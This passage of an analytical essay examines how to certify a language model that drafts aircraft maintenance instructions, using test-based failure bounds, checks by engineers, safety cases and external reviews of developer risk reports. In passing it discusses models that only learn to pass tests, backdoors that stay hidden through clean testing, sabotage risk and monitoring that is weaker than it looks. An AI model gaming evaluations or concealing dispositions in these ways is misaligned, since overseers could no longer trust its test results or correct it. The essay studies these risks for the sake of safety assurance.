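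Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the tests. The 300 torque examples raise the same doubt on a smaller scale, because the model may have learned to leave a gap whenever it lacks a value, or only when the prompt looks like one of those examples.

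An auditor of a language model also has no clear stopping point, unlike an engineer who can account for every line of code.

### What 1,000 clean drafts prove

Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 representative jobs and finds no serious error. The bound used for service history then gives, at 95% confidence:

−ln(0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 0.3%

At 10,000 drafts a year, a failure rate just under that limit would produce about 30 faulty drafts. A public service used a million times a day could have 3,000 failures a day and still be consistent with the same test result. The true number could be far lower, but the test doesn't show that.

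A single serious error in the 1,000 drafts raises the bound to about 0.47%. The company would then correct the model and test it again, but a clean result on the same jobs would be weaker evidence because the developers would already have seen them. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team hold the final test set and tell developers only the general features of any failures. They also avoid splitting pictures from the same landing between the training and test sets. Their test set has 3,488 pictures from only nine flights, so it contains far fewer than 3,488 independent trials. A thousand drafts about the same brake unit would have the same problem.

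The bound also depends on which jobs come up. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that a model with fixed weights gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. Its failures look random only because the inputs vary. Pai therefore defines the failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x with a wrong answer

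A language model's output may be partly random, but the company can largely prevent this by always selecting the most probable token.

Now suppose the model gets 2% of hydraulic jobs wrong and everything else right. If hydraulic jobs make up 5% of the work, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and the model has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an error. If the company then uses the same model for a new fleet where hydraulic jobs make up 40% of the work, the failure rate rises to 0.8%, well above the tested bound.

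Even low-criticality uses can require more than 1,000 tests. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure, since the pilot should still see the sign. After dividing the safety target among the parts of the system, Pai allows the component that contains the model 2 failures in 10,000 flights. Supporting that figure with failure-free flights alone would take about 15,000 of them. The component confirms a sign if the model detects it in a set number of 12 images, so the model can miss it in some of them. The maintenance company can similarly design its process so that one faulty draft doesn't lead to a faulty repair.

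### Limits on use and the engineer's check

Durand and colleagues show how limits on how a model is used can make up for its shortcomings. They estimated 5.8 failures in 1,000 approaches, 58 times their target of one in 10,000. They had stopped the calculation early to illustrate what an applicant could do next. One suggestion was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better.

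The maintenance company could allow drafts for wheels, brakes and cabin equipment but exclude flight controls and engines. A computer can't judge whether a job is routine as easily as it can measure the distance to a runway, so the company should use the manual's own task codes and have an ordinary program reject any code that isn't on the approved list.

The engineer's check needs evidence too. The company could plant errors in 100 drafts, without telling the engineers which ones, and remove them before the drafts reach a mechanic. If the engineers catch all 100, the rate at which they miss such errors is below about 3% at 95% confidence. Combining the two bounds gives:

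0.3% × 3% = 0.009%

That is about one uncaught error in 11,000 drafts, or roughly one a year. The confidence that both bounds hold is lower than for either alone, but still at least 90%.

This calculation assumes that the model's own errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones. A language model's mistakes can be plausible, such as a torque value that is correct for the neighbouring bolt. The engineer also won't notice a missing step if they check the draft against the same incomplete manual pages that the system gave the model, so they should open the manual independently. The company should also keep planting occasional errors, because someone who has approved hundreds of correct drafts may start reading less carefully.

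*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) includes usability in a certification scheme for Level D systems. In its case study, a fine-tuned model identifies vehicles from a surveillance aircraft. The system got low usability scores because people had trouble interpreting its decisions in complex, fast-changing situations. An engineer with ten minutes to approve a long draft could have similar trouble interpreting it.

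### Safety cases for updated and derivative models

The company could present this evidence as a safety case, which it would have to update as the model changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes developing a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing. The developer defines each version's scope and limits and makes a "marginal" claim comparing the new version with the old one. The evidence includes repeated tests, incident trends and records of who approved each release, all traceable to earlier versions.

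A marginal claim can be hard to prove. Suppose the old model makes 10 minor errors in 1,000 drafts and the updated one makes 14 in another 1,000. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the company has no good evidence that the update raised the error rate. But the new model could still be up to about 1.2 points worse, at 95% confidence. The company should also compare every version with the first one it approved, because small losses can add up. If it accepts each update that is at most 0.2 points worse than the last, ten updates could raise the error rate from 1% to 3%.

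The first marginal claim for a fine-tuned model would be that it is no less safe than its base model. That claim is useful only if someone has shown that the base model is safe enough for the same work. Nobody has assessed this base model for drafting maintenance instructions, so the company has to make its first safety case without that comparison.

A developer can also write a safety case for models it has not yet built. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions based on aims the developers didn't intend. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this assessment would also apply to future models within a specified scope.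 The FAA's acceptance letters for reusable components are similar, but they cover unchanged software in new products.

Sridhar and colleagues call for recertification after significant updates but admit that their case study had no structured way of managing updates. Their scheme also combines results into a score out of 100, which can hide such a gap. If three of four equally weighted areas score 95 and the fourth scores 45, the average is 82.5, which counts as "Strong Assurance". DO-178C requires a developer to meet every applicable objective, so good testing can't compensate for poor version control.

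*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) seeks a stronger kind of evidence, a proof that an update is safe. Such a proof requires a precise statement of what the model must still do after the update. The company could write one for the format of a torque value, but it could hardly write one for a complete and correct repair instruction.

### How far outside reviewers trust the developers' arguments

The developer of a base model has most of the records that the maintenance company lacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such records to argue that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the developer hasn't discovered. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. The maintenance company could try to assess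 its model's behaviour, but it knows too little about the base model's training to analyse it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

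The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the publication process didn't change its conclusions.

METR's earlier reviews relied partly on service history. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating AI research. It again accepted the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate and took later public experience into account. Neither service history nor an argument based on limited capabilities carries over automatically to a more capable model.

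These reviews concern catastrophic risks, so they don't show how reliably a model copies torque values. They do suggest that even a developer with complete training records can't rule out hidden dispositions from those records alone. The maintenance company can't make a stronger case than Anthropic about what its model might be disposed to do, but it can make a much narrower claim about errors in brake instructions that an engineer has checked.

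### Barring models without records, or limiting what they do

Some might argue that the company shouldn't use a base model without proper records for anything critical. The best reason is that test statistics work only for failures that show up at some rate in the test inputs, and a planted backdoor may stay hidden through a million clean tests. Records of where the data came from and who could alter it are among the few kinds of evidence that address this risk. A fault in a popular base model could also affect thousands of models derived from it. If aviation customers refused undocumented models, developers would have a commercial reason to keep better records.

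But records don't prove that a model is safe. Hahm and colleagues built a set of training documents that somebody could read in full without foreseeing the habits they would produce together. METR also had doubts about Anthropic's argument, even though Anthropic had full access to its own records. A ban on only undocumented models could therefore lead people to trust documented ones too much.

Durand and colleagues make the best case for relying on behaviour. They choose not to look inside the model, and argue that an authority can rebuild it and verify its performance from the description of the network, its weights and the certification data. Many different models could come from the same training data, so records of those data don't determine what the finished model will do. They recommend keeping such records, including for pretrained models, but consider them less important for certification.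 They compare their approach to how engineers qualify hardware. Their model, a runway detector, is a small part of a larger system that checks its output for consistency and compares it with other position estimates. Xwing was using this work to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

A ban could also reduce safety, because the alternative to an undocumented model might be a well-documented one that makes more mistakes, or a tired engineer writing instructions at the end of a night shift.

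The behavioural case is harder to make for language models. Durand and colleagues could describe their example mainly by the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and then search for failures in simulated approaches. Nobody can classify all possible fault descriptions and manual pages by a few variables like these. Their detector was also a Level C function, with a target of one failure in 10,000 approaches, and they don't show that the method could support the far lower failure rates required at Level A.

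Which position is more convincing depends on whether something outside the model can catch its mistakes. For a brake change, a program can check the torque values, an engineer can compare every step with the manual, and the company can measure how often both checks fail. Behavioural evidence with tight limits seems sufficient there, even without the base model's training records. It would not be sufficient if the company let the same model decide, without an engineer, whether an aircraft with a cracked wing fitting could fly. A thousand correct decisions would still allow a failure rate of about one in 330, and there is no accepted way to calculate how much that rate would fall with better training records.
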